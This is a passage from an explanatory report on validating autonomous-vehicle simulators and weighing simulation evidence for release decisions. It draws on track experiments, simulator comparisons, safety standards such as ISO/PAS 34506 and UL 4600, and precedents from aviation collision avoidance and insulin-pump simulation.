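No simulator is right about everything, so the developer first writes down what it has to predict correctly. This might be whether the car avoids a cut-in at 80 to 130 km/h on dry roads in daylight. Industry practice already requires something similar. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, applies to the tools used to test safety-critical decisions, according to *Automotive Industry Insights* from ASAM, a body that writes standards for vehicle testing. A developer has to specify what each tool is for and show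 that it meets that specification.

### A simulator for what?

The claim determines which parts of the simulator have to be accurate.

| Claim | What the simulator must get right | What it can simplify |
|---|---|---|
| The planning software chooses a safe response to a cut-in | How both cars move, how hard the car brakes, delays in detection | The appearance of the road |
| The perception software detects a pedestrian in low sun | Glare, shadows, lidar reflections, the pedestrian's shape and clothing | How traffic reacts afterwards |
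| The car crashes less than once per million miles | All of the above, and how often each danger occurs | Very little |

A simulator that gives the planning software the exact position of every vehicle can test its decisions cheaply, but it cannot test whether the cameras would have detected those vehicles. It can also make the planning software look better than it is. If real perception takes 0.2 seconds longer than the simulator assumes, a car closing on another at 40 km/h will be 2.2 metres nearer to it than in the simulation when it begins to react. Engineers can measure such delays on the road and add them to the simulation.

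A simulator can produce photorealistic images and still get the physics wrong. If it renders rain realistically but uses the wrong tyre grip, it may be useful for testing cameras but not for predicting whether the car will stop in time.

### Checking the code, then the parts

Verification means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly. For example, a car braking at 6 m/s² from 100 km/h should stop in 64.3 metres. A program that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, moving the car at the speed it had when each step began, will give about 65.0 metres. With steps of 0.15 seconds, it will give 66.4. The error should shrink in proportion to the step size, and if it does not, the code probably contains a mistake.

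Validation means checking that the simulator's equations describe the real world. Engineers should do this separately for the vehicle, the sensors and the other road users.

To check the simulator's model of the vehicle, testers can brake a real car from several speeds, on wet and dry surfaces, and compare its stopping distances with the simulated ones. If the real car decelerates at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 77 metres to stop from 100 km/h, 13 metres more than the simulator predicts.

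Testers can check the simulated sensors by placing a pedestrian dummy at measured distances, recreating the scene in the simulator, and running the same perception software on the real and simulated readings. They then check whether the software detects the dummy at the same moment in both, because two images that look identical to a person can still produce different outputs from a neural network.

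Road-user models need to be compared with recorded speeds, gaps and reactions, including those in near misses. As the Michigan traffic model showed, a model can match overall crash statistics and still have large errors in the details.

In all three cases, engineers should set some recordings aside. If they adjust the tyre model until it reproduces ten braking tests, they can no longer use those tests to show that the model is right.

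Errors in separate parts of a simulator can cancel out, so comparing whole runs is not enough. Suppose a real car starts braking after 0.1 seconds and slows at 6 m/s², while the simulated car starts after 0.43 seconds and slows at 7 m/s². From 100 km/h, both stop in 67 metres. From 130 km/h, the simulated car's stopping distance is almost 4 metres too short.

The European Commission's guidance follows a similar order. Ciuffo and colleagues begin with how the developer manages and describes its simulation tools, then cover verification and validation, and assess credibility last. The guidance is voluntary, so a manufacturer can use another method that meets the regulation.

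### Repeating simulated tests on a track

After checking the parts, the developer compares whole runs. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the clearest early experiments of this kind. The researchers built a detailed simulation of a Californian test track and used Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's driving software. In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on.

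They simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which is only slightly more than the distance from the car's centre to its front bumper. About 2% of the runs were unsafe.

The researchers then chose seven cases to repeat with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe.

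| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

The simulator worked well for choosing track tests. The eight cases chosen using the simulator produced five unsafe runs, whereas eight chosen at random would produce an average of 0.16 if 2% of all cases are unsafe. This matters because track testing takes a lot of staff time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

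The evidence that a simulated pass means a real pass is weaker. Of 15 track runs that the simulator predicted would be safe, 14 were. Even if those runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unsafe runs would be 28%. The simulator was also far off on the unsafe run, predicting a closest distance of 5.85 metres when the distance on the track was 1.94 metres.

Some of the mismatch came from the equipment, because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended and its timing varied. In five track runs of one test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. To separate this variation from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings. The largest mismatch in position or timing between the real and simulated paths still averaged 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with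 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

They also looked at why the car failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, the likely cause was the planning software, which kept switching between yielding and going first. But in the run that ended in a collision, the perception software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which a simulator that supplied exact positions could not have reproduced.

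Driving software and simulators have both changed a great deal since this experiment. The Michigan researchers' 2026 track laps with Autoware are a more recent comparison, but there were too few laps to check the simulated crash rate.

### Turning disagreement into a safety margin

A developer can use the measured errors to decide which simulated passes to trust. Suppose it performs ten cut-ins on a track and simulates each again with the recorded speeds and gaps. The simulator makes the closest gap between the cars 0.5 metres too large on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the allowance for the next case, at 95% confidence, is

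0.5 + 1.83 × 0.8 × √(1 + 1/10) = 2.0 metres

The factor 1.83 is larger than the usual 1.645 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A simulated pass with a closest gap of 5 metres is then fairly convincing, but one with a gap of 1.5 metres is inconclusive. The developer should repeat that test on the track or count it as a failure.

The allowance applies only to conditions like those in the ten tests, so if all ten took place on a dry road, it does not cover wet roads.

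### When two simulators disagree

Track tests are slow, so researchers often run the same scenario in a second simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did this for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The same tests revealed different safety violations in each simulator, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) points out that this early comparison did not include a physical vehicle, so it could not show which simulator was closer to reality.

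More recent experiments also find large disagreements. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used three simulators to test three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. They searched for winding roads on which the car left its lane, then repeated some of the failures five times in each simulator the search had not used. On average, only 47% of the failures found with one simulator recurred every time in the other two.

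When the search used two simulators and looked for roads on which the system failed in both, 70% of the failures it found recurred in the third. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because those failures had already occurred in two simulators. With the same pair of simulators, the rate was 99% for one network and 25% for another, so a developer cannot assume that a pair that worked for one system will work for the next.

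A failure that appears in all three simulators probably comes from the car's software, but a failure in only one may still be real. That simulator may be the only one that models the cause, such as tyre slip in a tight bend. Simulators can also give the same result because they share an error, and two of the three in this study use the same game engine.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed simulators with simple ones, which simplified perception or physics to save time. For example, one simple simulator supplied exact positions and used a basic model of steering, while its detailed counterpart simulated lidar and the forces on the car. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

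Those figures sound better than they are, because most scenarios were passes. In the comparison behind the 78.5%, one simulator reported a failure in close to 18% of scenarios and the other in close to 7%. If their results were unrelated, both would report a pass in about 76% of scenarios and a failure in about 1%, so they would agree 77% or 78% of the time by chance. The same calculation for the lower figure gives 67%, so the two simulators agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and at most about a quarter of either simulator's failures also occurred in the other.

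The difference was greatest for cut-ins. Six searches with the simple simulator ran 3,675 cut-in tests and found no failures that the detailed one confirmed. Searches with the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests. A developer that used only the simple simulator would have concluded that the system handled cut-ins well.

SimFusion tries to get the benefits of both by predicting, for each scenario, whether the two simulators will agree. It uses the simple one when agreement is likely and the detailed one otherwise. In the same amount of time, it found about twice as many confirmed failures as searching with the detailed simulator alone. But when the researchers used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple one, 20% failed for emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX. The method is therefore useful for finding failures but unsuitable for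 showing that few remain.

The researchers used the detailed simulator as the standard throughout but did not compare it with a real car. Comparing two simulators can therefore reveal that something is wrong, but only a real measurement can show which is right.

### When one simulator gives two answers

A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated identical tests in five set-ups using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and what they measured, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. In one test, the car missed a bicycle on one run and hit it on the next. In another, it drove normally on the first run, but on the fifth it left the road, entered a car park and crashed into a building.

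*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, reports that the problem persists with a more recent driving system. When 220 short routes were repeated in the CARLA simulator, 43.6% had inconsistent results, and verdicts on collisions with other vehicles were among the most affected. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were inconsistent. But the two simulators ran different driving software and different scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulator.

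Repeating the same simulated test can give different results, partly because many driving simulators use engines designed for video games. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) identified this as a weakness of the simulator CARLA. A game engine splits its calculations between processors to produce images quickly, and the order in which they finish can change. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A difference of a millimetre can grow once other vehicles react to it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists further causes in a robot simulation, including communication delays and variations in the neural network's running time.

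This can mislead a developer that runs each test only once. Suppose a car crashes in 30% of identical reruns of a scenario. If the developer runs the scenario once before a software update and once after it, there is a 21% chance of a pass followed by a crash, even if the update changed nothing. There is an equal chance that the update will appear to have fixed a crash. Adaptive stress testing also works less well, because the adversary can no longer return to a promising moment by reusing the same random seeds.

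Some variation between simulator runs is realistic, since real braking distances and reaction times vary too. Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish deliberate randomness, which testers can control with a seed, from accidental randomness, which they cannot. A developer should remove as much accidental variation as it can, then run each important case many times and report the share of runs that fail. It should keep cases with inconsistent results, because these are often the ones where a small change decides whether the car crashes, and Fremont and colleagues suggest that large variation may mean the driving software itself is too sensitive.

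### Replays and generated worlds

The simulators in these experiments mostly use roads and vehicles that people designed. Developers increasingly build simulations from recorded drives instead, which removes some errors and introduces others.

The simplest method is log replay, which runs the driving software on sensor data recorded during a real trip. The data include real rain, glare and dirt, so the method is good for testing perception. It becomes unreliable once the software acts differently from the car that made the recording. If a new version brakes at 6 m/s² half a second earlier, two seconds later it is more than 5 metres behind its recorded position, and the recorded images show the road from the wrong place. Other road users also don't react to the change, so a recorded car behind may drive into the one that braked early, although a real driver would have slowed down.

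Reactive traffic agents replace those recorded movements with models that respond to the tested car. This removes many false crashes, but the simulated drivers can yield too readily. If they all brake whenever the automated car pulls out, the simulation won't show that the car pulls out too often. Simulated drivers can also drive badly, as in the AV-Fuzzer tests, where they caused most of the crashes.

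Engineers can correct the images with neural scene reconstruction. A program fits a three-dimensional model to recordings of a street and produces the view from a slightly different position. This keeps the appearance of the real street, and engineers don't have to draw it by hand. The views are most reliable near the original route. If the car moves into the next lane, the program may have to fill in surfaces that no camera saw, such as the far side of a parked van, and the result can be blurred or wrong. Shadows and wet patches from the day of the recording can also remain when engineers change the weather.

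A learned world model, such as the Waymo World Model of 2026, goes further and generates what happens next, including the movements of other road users and the sensor readings. Such models let engineers test rare events in realistic surroundings without building every object or writing every rule.

A generated world can also go wrong in ways that a conventional simulator usually does not. A cyclist can disappear behind a lorry and never come out, or a car can change length between frames. Small errors can accumulate because each new moment builds on the last. Sometimes the model produces a plausible outcome that does not follow from the car's action. For example, if pedestrians in the training data usually stepped back when a car failed to slow down, the model might show a pedestrian doing the same, and the car would pass a test it should have failed.

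Training the world model and the driving software on the same data causes a problem that is harder to notice. If that data has no images of an overturned lorry from above, the world model may draw one that looks like an ordinary lorry, which the driving software then recognises. How often an event occurs in a generated world is also no evidence of how often it occurs on the road, because it depends on the training data and on what engineers ask for.

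Engineers can test a world model by giving it the start of a recorded drive that was not in its training data, together with the car's later actions, and comparing the generated continuation with the real one. But such recordings show only what happened after the action the car took. A track allows a better test because engineers can stage the same cut-in twice, with the car braking early in one run and late in the other. They give the model the early-braking run, have it generate the late-braking run, and compare the result with the recording of that run.

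### A standard for qualifying simulators

Until late 2026, there was no internationally agreed method for judging whether a driving simulator could be trusted. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on 5 November 2026 that the International Organization for Standardization had published one, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Researchers from the University of Warwick and the Canadian transport department led the work. The document can support the evidence on simulator credibility that UN Regulation 185 requires, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

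The standard sets out three levels for qualifying a simulator (a "virtual test environment" in the standard). The table applies these levels to the cut-in simulator, using example questions that are not the standard's wording.

| Level | A question the developer would have to answer |
|---|---|
| Performance of the simulator | How closely do simulated braking distances and gaps match those measured on the track? |
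| Process of developing it | Who checked the tyre model, and what do engineers retest when they change it? |
| Use of the simulator | Did the testers stay within the speeds and weather for which they had validated it? |

All three are necessary because a simulator that performs well in a demonstration can still be unreliable in practice. An engineer might change the tyre model the following month, or a tester might use a simulator validated on dry roads to approve a car for snow.

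It is unclear how well the standard will suit learned world models, which have no tyre equation to inspect. A policy lead at Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that the company looked forward to seeing it develop further to cover the latest simulation methods.

Other industries have had similar standards for longer. NASA-STD-7009, written after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, has engineers grade a model on several factors, such as its validation, the quality of its input data and its history of use, so that decision-makers can see where the evidence is weak. ASME V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices, bases the amount of evidence needed on risk, meaning how heavily a decision relies on the model and how seriously a wrong decision could harm a patient.

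The medical approach is useful for driving too. A simulator needs much stronger validation when a developer uses it as the main evidence that a car avoids pedestrians than when it only helps choose track tests. A mistake in the first case could kill someone, while a mistake in the second wastes some testing time.

The last step is to write down where testers may not use the simulator. For the cut-in example, the developer might exclude wet roads, lorries and any claim about perception, and require a track test whenever the simulated gap falls below 2 metres. The developer should also require new validation after a change to the brakes, the tyres or the simulator itself. If the operating domain includes wet roads, the developer has to get evidence for them elsewhere or remove them from the domain.

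## Judging whether simulation can justify release

Suppose the robotaxi developer has a validated simulator and an estimated crash rate below its target. Its cars have driven five million miles on public roads without a crash, far too few to confirm the target for fatal crashes. The developer must decide whether the simulation results can make up for the missing road miles.

### The argument, premise by premise

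Simulation justifies release if four premises are true:

1. The simulated scenarios represent the conditions the car will meet in service.
2. The simulator reproduces the failures that matter.
3. The software in the tests is the software in the released car.
4. The estimated failure rate, including its uncertainty, meets the target.

The first premise is false if the road contains dangerous events that the scenarios leave out or make far too rare. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer that simulates 10 billion miles based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, then tests the car on the road for 10 million miles. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 100 types of event this rare, about 37 will be missing, and the car will meet one of them about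 every 2.7 million miles. If one in 43 of those encounters were fatal, they alone would reach the robotaxi developer's limit of one fatal crash per 118 million miles. Simulating another 90 billion miles from the same recordings would not reveal the missing events. The road test would include only about four of these encounters, and probably none would be fatal.

If a car passes a test in simulation but fails the same test on a track, that is evidence against the second premise. Timing causes some of these failures. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) warns that fixed-step simulations can hide missed deadlines, out-of-date sensor readings and clocks that disagree. Such a simulator can pause the traffic while the driving software finishes its calculations. If the software usually takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5, a real car at 100 km/h travels an extra 11 metres before it responds in the slow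 cases. Simulating only the average delay would also hide these cases, so engineers need hardware-in-the-loop tests under a realistic load.

*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of about 110 studies of rare driving situations, found limitations in scenarios or data in 71% of them and problems with simulation in 46%. These figures don't measure how serious the limitations were, but they suggest that developers should worry about their scenarios and data at least as much as about the simulation itself.

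The third premise can fail even when the tested and released software files are identical, which a developer can easily check. The simulation may have bypassed part of the system, as the Michigan tests bypassed Autoware's perception software. The premise also fails if the released car has a different computer or a camera in a different place.

The fourth premise is false if the upper confidence bound is above the target. It can look true by luck when a developer repeatedly changes and retests the software. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass. Simulation makes this more likely because another attempt takes so little effort. A developer can guard against it by reserving some scenarios for the final test and replacing them after each use. Koopman and Wagner warn of a related mistake, training the software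 on the data meant for validating it.

### What a billion clean miles leave out

Call a failure hidden if the simulator cannot reproduce it, and visible if it can. Suppose the car drives a billion simulated miles without a crash, in addition to its five million clean road miles. The zero-failure formula gives these upper confidence bounds:

visible failures: 3 / 1,000,000,000 = 3 per billion miles

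hidden failures: 3 / 5,000,000 = 6 per 10 million miles, or 600 per billion

The total is 603 crashes per billion miles, or about one every 1.7 million miles. Driving a trillion simulated miles would only reduce it to about 600. The simulation does not improve the bound, because the road miles were free of both visible and hidden failures and so give a bound of 600 per billion by themselves.

This is low enough for the robotaxi developer's target of one police-reported crash per 600,000 miles, but about 70 times too high for the fatal-crash target. To bound hidden failures at the fatal-crash target, the developer would need 354 million clean road miles, exactly as many as without a simulator, so it is still in the approval trap.

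The calculation is harsh because it assumes nothing about how common hidden failures are. If the developer could show that hidden failures make up at most half of all failures, the total failure rate would be at most 6 per billion miles, or one per 167 million, which would meet even the fatal-crash target. Much of the dispute about simulation is therefore about what share of failures is hidden.

Developers can estimate that share from near misses. The website Driverless Future argues that developers should measure how often a car gets into safety-critical situations, because these are much more common than crashes. A developer could recreate each on-road near miss in its simulator and check whether the car makes the same mistake. If it recreated 300 and the car repeated its mistake every time, the upper confidence bound on the hidden share of near misses would be 1%.

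This would be some of the best evidence a developer could offer for its simulator, but it has weaknesses. The car's own records may not show a near miss with a cyclist it never detected, so someone has to look for near misses independently, for example by reviewing the video. Crashes may also have different causes from near misses.

The hidden share also rises as the developer fixes the faults found in simulation. Suppose an early version of the car would crash 100 times in 100 million miles, and the simulator can reproduce 95 of those crashes. The developer fixes the faults behind 94 of them. Six crashes remain and five are hidden, so the hidden share has risen from 5% to 83%. An estimate based on the early version's near misses would be badly wrong for the released car.

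### Why developers need simulation anyway

Testers cannot stage rare and dangerous events in large numbers. At the pace of the Californian pedestrian experiment, 10,000 track tests would take 200 working days, while a hundred simulators running one test a minute would finish in less than two hours. Simulation also helps in medicine. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes using it to test automatic insulin pumps with lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals the patient did not announce. Some of these tests would be impractical or unethical with patients.

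Simulation also lets a developer retest every release. Koopman and Wagner doubt that testing before release can prove a car safe, and they think a company probably could not afford to repeat a full-scale road test for each software update. Even a company with an excellent road record therefore needs simulation to check whether an update has broken something.

Road testing also puts the public at risk. Even if a car is 20% safer than human drivers, about 96 people would be expected to die during the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated it would take to show this. Human drivers would have killed about 120 people over the same distance, so the test would save lives if the car is as safe as the developer hopes, but the developer doesn't know that when the test begins.

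*The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) called the validation of autonomous systems infeasible without a growing emphasis on simulation. This is a good reason to use simulation, but it would be just as good if the simulator were inaccurate, so it does not show that simulation results are enough to justify release.

### The case against

Manufacturers often cite the number of miles their cars have driven in simulation. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues that this figure has "no technical value" unless the manufacturer explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones. The manufacturer would have to show that the simulated miles cover the many types of road, traffic and weather, but he argues that no adequate criteria exist for judging this coverage.

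The criticism is right about raw mileage, since a car can drive a billion simulated miles around an empty block. It is weaker against a crash rate estimated from a naturalistic traffic model. Such an estimate does not need to include every situation, just as an opinion poll does not need to include every voter. But the simulated traffic has to match real traffic, and the developer needs road data to show that it does.

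Another objection is that a short simulated test can give a different result from the same situation in the middle of a drive. Li and colleagues found that seven of the eight autopilots they tested braked inconsistently. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test started with it driving at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed while braking from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. In another test, the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator got through a junction safely, but it crashed when the researchers restarted it from a position and speed it had passed through on that run. Developers can reduce this problem by simulating longer drives, so that the software reaches each situation as it would on the road, but this takes more computing time.

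Sifakis and his colleagues also argue that a safety-critical system should fail no more than about once per 100 million hours, and that existing test methods cannot demonstrate this. At 30 mph, that is one failure every 3 billion miles, and human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes about 50 times as often. Even if simulation cannot show that a system meets Sifakis's target, it might still show that the system meets a target of half the human rate of fatal crashes.

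Sifakis's more general point, that testing can reveal defects in an AI system but never prove their absence, also applies to road tests, so it is an argument against relying on any kind of testing to establish very high reliability. He hopes engineers can compensate by building systems whose knowledge is explicit, but he calls this only a potential avenue.

Koopman and Wagner object to requiring proof of safety before release, because they expect that even after analysis, simulation and road testing, developers will know only that a car is safe as far as they can tell. They would allow release if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, the company has followed sound engineering practices, and it commits to investigating every incident, including near misses. Simulation can support that expectation, but the people who share the road with the car bear the remaining risk. Koopman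 and Wagner therefore reject the promise of later bug fixes as an excuse for releasing a poor system.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has relied on simulation for decades to judge collision-avoidance systems, because near mid-air collisions are too rare to measure in flight tests. Engineers use an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. They build it from radar recordings, which give realistic speeds, turns and climb rates. They then simulate each encounter with and without the system and calculate

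risk ratio = chance of a near-collision with the system / chance without it

For example, if a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near-collisions without the system and 200 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. Some of the 200 may be encounters that would have ended safely if the system had not told a pilot to climb or descend, so engineers count those separately.

The risk ratio does not depend on how often encounters happen, which removes one of the largest sources of error in a simulated crash rate. It does depend on how pilots respond. Suppose the ratio is 0.05 when every pilot obeys the system. If pilots ignored it in 10% of encounters and got no benefit in those cases, the ratio would be

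0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

or almost three times as high.

A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed how much this matters. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and 71 people died. Engineers later revised TCAS to reverse its instructions more reliably when one crew does not follow them.

Regulators approved the decision rules in TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, partly on evidence from simulation. Engineers also flight-tested both systems, and airlines tried TCAS in regular service before the United States made it mandatory. Both systems back up pilots and, usually, a controller, whereas a driverless car has no driver to correct a failure that its simulator could not reproduce.

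### The insulin simulator that replaced animal trials

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their blood glucose with a sensor and uses software to control an insulin pump. If it delivers too much insulin, it can cause hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood glucose that can be fatal.

According to Cobelli (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator on 18 January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of these systems. The universities of Virginia and Padua had developed it. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its virtual patients, who comprise 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator also reproduces the errors of three glucose sensors and insulin delivery by two pumps. It can simulate a day of treatment for one patient in under two seconds, according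 to *Diabetes Technology*.

To validate the virtual patients, the developers checked that the patients' responses to insulin varied as much as those of real people. They also compared simulated glucose levels with those of children in a clinical study and of adults in whom researchers had deliberately caused moderate hypoglycaemia.

In April 2008, the FDA allowed a human trial of an artificial pancreas on the basis of simulated tests alone. But Kovatchev and colleagues describe simulation as a prerequisite for clinical trials and not a substitute for them. The Boeing 777, which they cite as a precedent for designing a complex system by computer, also went through extensive ground and flight tests.

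Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in later trials of automatic insulin control than in the 2008 simulator. The simulator had therefore underestimated one of the main dangers of the treatment, even though its developers had checked it against real cases of hypoglycaemia. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* lists the changes made in 2013, which included a stronger model of how insulin acts at low glucose levels and the addition of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

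The 2009 paper acknowledges another limitation, which is that the virtual patients' response to insulin did not change over the day because researchers lacked the data to model such changes. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the same meal therefore had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added these daily changes, extending the simulator's valid use from a single meal to a whole day.

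Simulation replaced most of the animal work in designing artificial pancreas software. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a 2018 review, states that nobody had used animals for this purpose since 2008. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that animals are still needed because a simulation cannot include every disturbance a real system will face.

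The FDA's decision is a good precedent for using simulation to decide whether a system is ready for its next test. Researchers first try an artificial pancreas in a controlled clinical setting, where staff can step in if a patient's glucose falls too low. The FDA did not accept the simulator as proof that patients could safely use the system at home, which is closer to what a developer claims when it releases a driverless taxi on simulation results alone.

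### Which release claims simulation can support

Simulation can support some claims by itself if the developer has already validated the simulator for them:

| Claim | Is simulation enough? |
|---|---|
| This version is too dangerous to release | Yes, if the crashes were avoidable and the simulator is credible for them |
| The planning software handles cut-ins at 80–130 km/h on dry roads | Yes, within the speeds and gaps for which track tests have validated the simulator |
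| The software is ready for track tests | Yes, because a hidden failure on a closed track need not endanger the public |
| The car is ready for public roads with a test driver | No, the developer also has to show that the driver can take over in time |
| The cameras will detect pedestrians in a new city | No, the developer needs recordings from that city |
| The car will have at most one fatal crash per 118 million miles | No, because the bound on hidden failures comes from road miles |

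Updates are a harder case. In the earlier example, a new version needed 73 million clean road miles if there was a 5% chance that it was worse than the old one, but only 19 million if the chance was 1%. Simulated tests could justify assuming the 1% chance if they reliably catch harmful updates. To show from its own history that they do, a company would need about 300 earlier updates that passed the tests, none of which made the car more dangerous on the road. At one update a month, that would take 25 years. Five years of monthly updates would be enough to support only the 5% figure.

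## Assembling the safety case and meeting the rules

By the end of testing, a developer may have thousands of simulation results, a few hundred track runs, several million road miles and a list of known faults. A safety case explains how this evidence supports the claim that the car is acceptably safe, so that someone who did not run the tests can check the reasoning.

### A small safety case

The writer of a safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Many engineers draw the result as a tree, using goal structuring notation.

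Suppose the robotaxi developer wants to add motorways to its service, in daylight and dry weather. One branch of the safety case deals with cut-ins. The developer allots cut-ins a fifth of its limit for police-reported crashes, so it claims that the car will have at most one avoidable cut-in crash per 3 million miles. The numbers in this example are invented, except those from earlier calculations.

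| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tests include the cut-ins that happen on these roads | Recordings of local traffic, in which every cut-in falls within the tested speeds and gaps |
| The planning software avoids every crash that the EU cut-in rule says it must | 1,460 concrete scenarios, each simulated many times without a crash |
| The simulator predicts the gap between the cars well enough | Ten track tests, plus a track test of every case with a simulated gap below 2 metres |
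| The car notices the cut-in quickly enough | 300 cut-ins staged on a track |
| The released car matches the one in the tests | A comparison of the software files, and hardware-in-the-loop tests of timing |

The developer staged the 300 cut-ins because of a doubt about the simulations, which supplied the other car's exact position and assumed that braking would start within 0.1 seconds. Real cameras and lidar might take longer. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, a reason why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. A good safety case records each defeater and the answer to it.

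On the track, the car started to brake in time in all 300 cut-ins. By the zero-failure formula, it is late in at most 1% of them. Suppose recorded traffic shows that one cut-in in 1,000 is so close that late braking would cause a crash. The crash rate is then at most

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 crash per 100,000 cut-ins

At two cut-ins an hour and 100 km/h, that is one crash per 3.1 million miles, which just meets the limit.

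The claim about crashes depends on all five supporting claims. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 23% if they are independent and could be as high as 25% if they are not. A developer that has 95% confidence in every part of its case therefore cannot claim 95% confidence in the whole.

### UL 4600 and the independent assessor

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, who objects to average crash rates as a safety target, led the early drafting. The standard is voluntary and does not set a maximum crash rate, a minimum mileage or a coverage percentage. The developer chooses these and has to justify them.

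Much of the standard lists things that can go wrong, such as dirty sensors, poor maintenance, passengers who misuse the car and kinds of road user missing from the training data. The safety case has to address each required item or explain why it does not apply. This helps developers catch hazards they forgot, but only those that somebody else thought of. The developer also has to choose measurements that will show, after release, whether any claims in the case are false.

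UL 4600 requires an assessment by someone independent of the people who wrote the case. The assessor checks whether the claims cover the whole system and whether the evidence supports them. In the cut-in example, an assessor might find that only 30 of the 300 track tests were close enough for late braking to matter. The 270 easier tests are weak evidence about close cut-ins, because in those the other car may be beside the automated one until the last moment, where the forward cameras see it poorly. With 30 clean tests, the upper confidence bound on the rate of late braking rises from 1% to 10%. The car could then crash as often as once per 310,000 miles, ten times the rate the developer allowed.

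The developer can answer by staging another 270 close cut-ins. That would take five to six days at the pace of the Californian pedestrian experiment. More simulations would not help, because they leave out the cameras.

Without a serious challenge of this kind, a safety case can do harm by making people overconfident. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had not checked the work properly. People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe and tend to look for evidence that it is, so an assessor has to look for evidence against it.

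### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), its safety staff describe twelve criteria for approving new driving software. One is the collision-avoidance test against NIEON, the company's model of an attentive driver. Another is the crash risk that simulation predicts for the planned service. Others cover cybersecurity, whether the car obeys traffic rules, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often it blocks traffic.

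Waymo judges a new version on many criteria, so one that crashes less because it often stops in the road could pass on crash risk and still fail on blocking traffic. But Waymo doesn't publish its thresholds for these criteria, so outsiders cannot check how demanding they are or whether a particular release met them.

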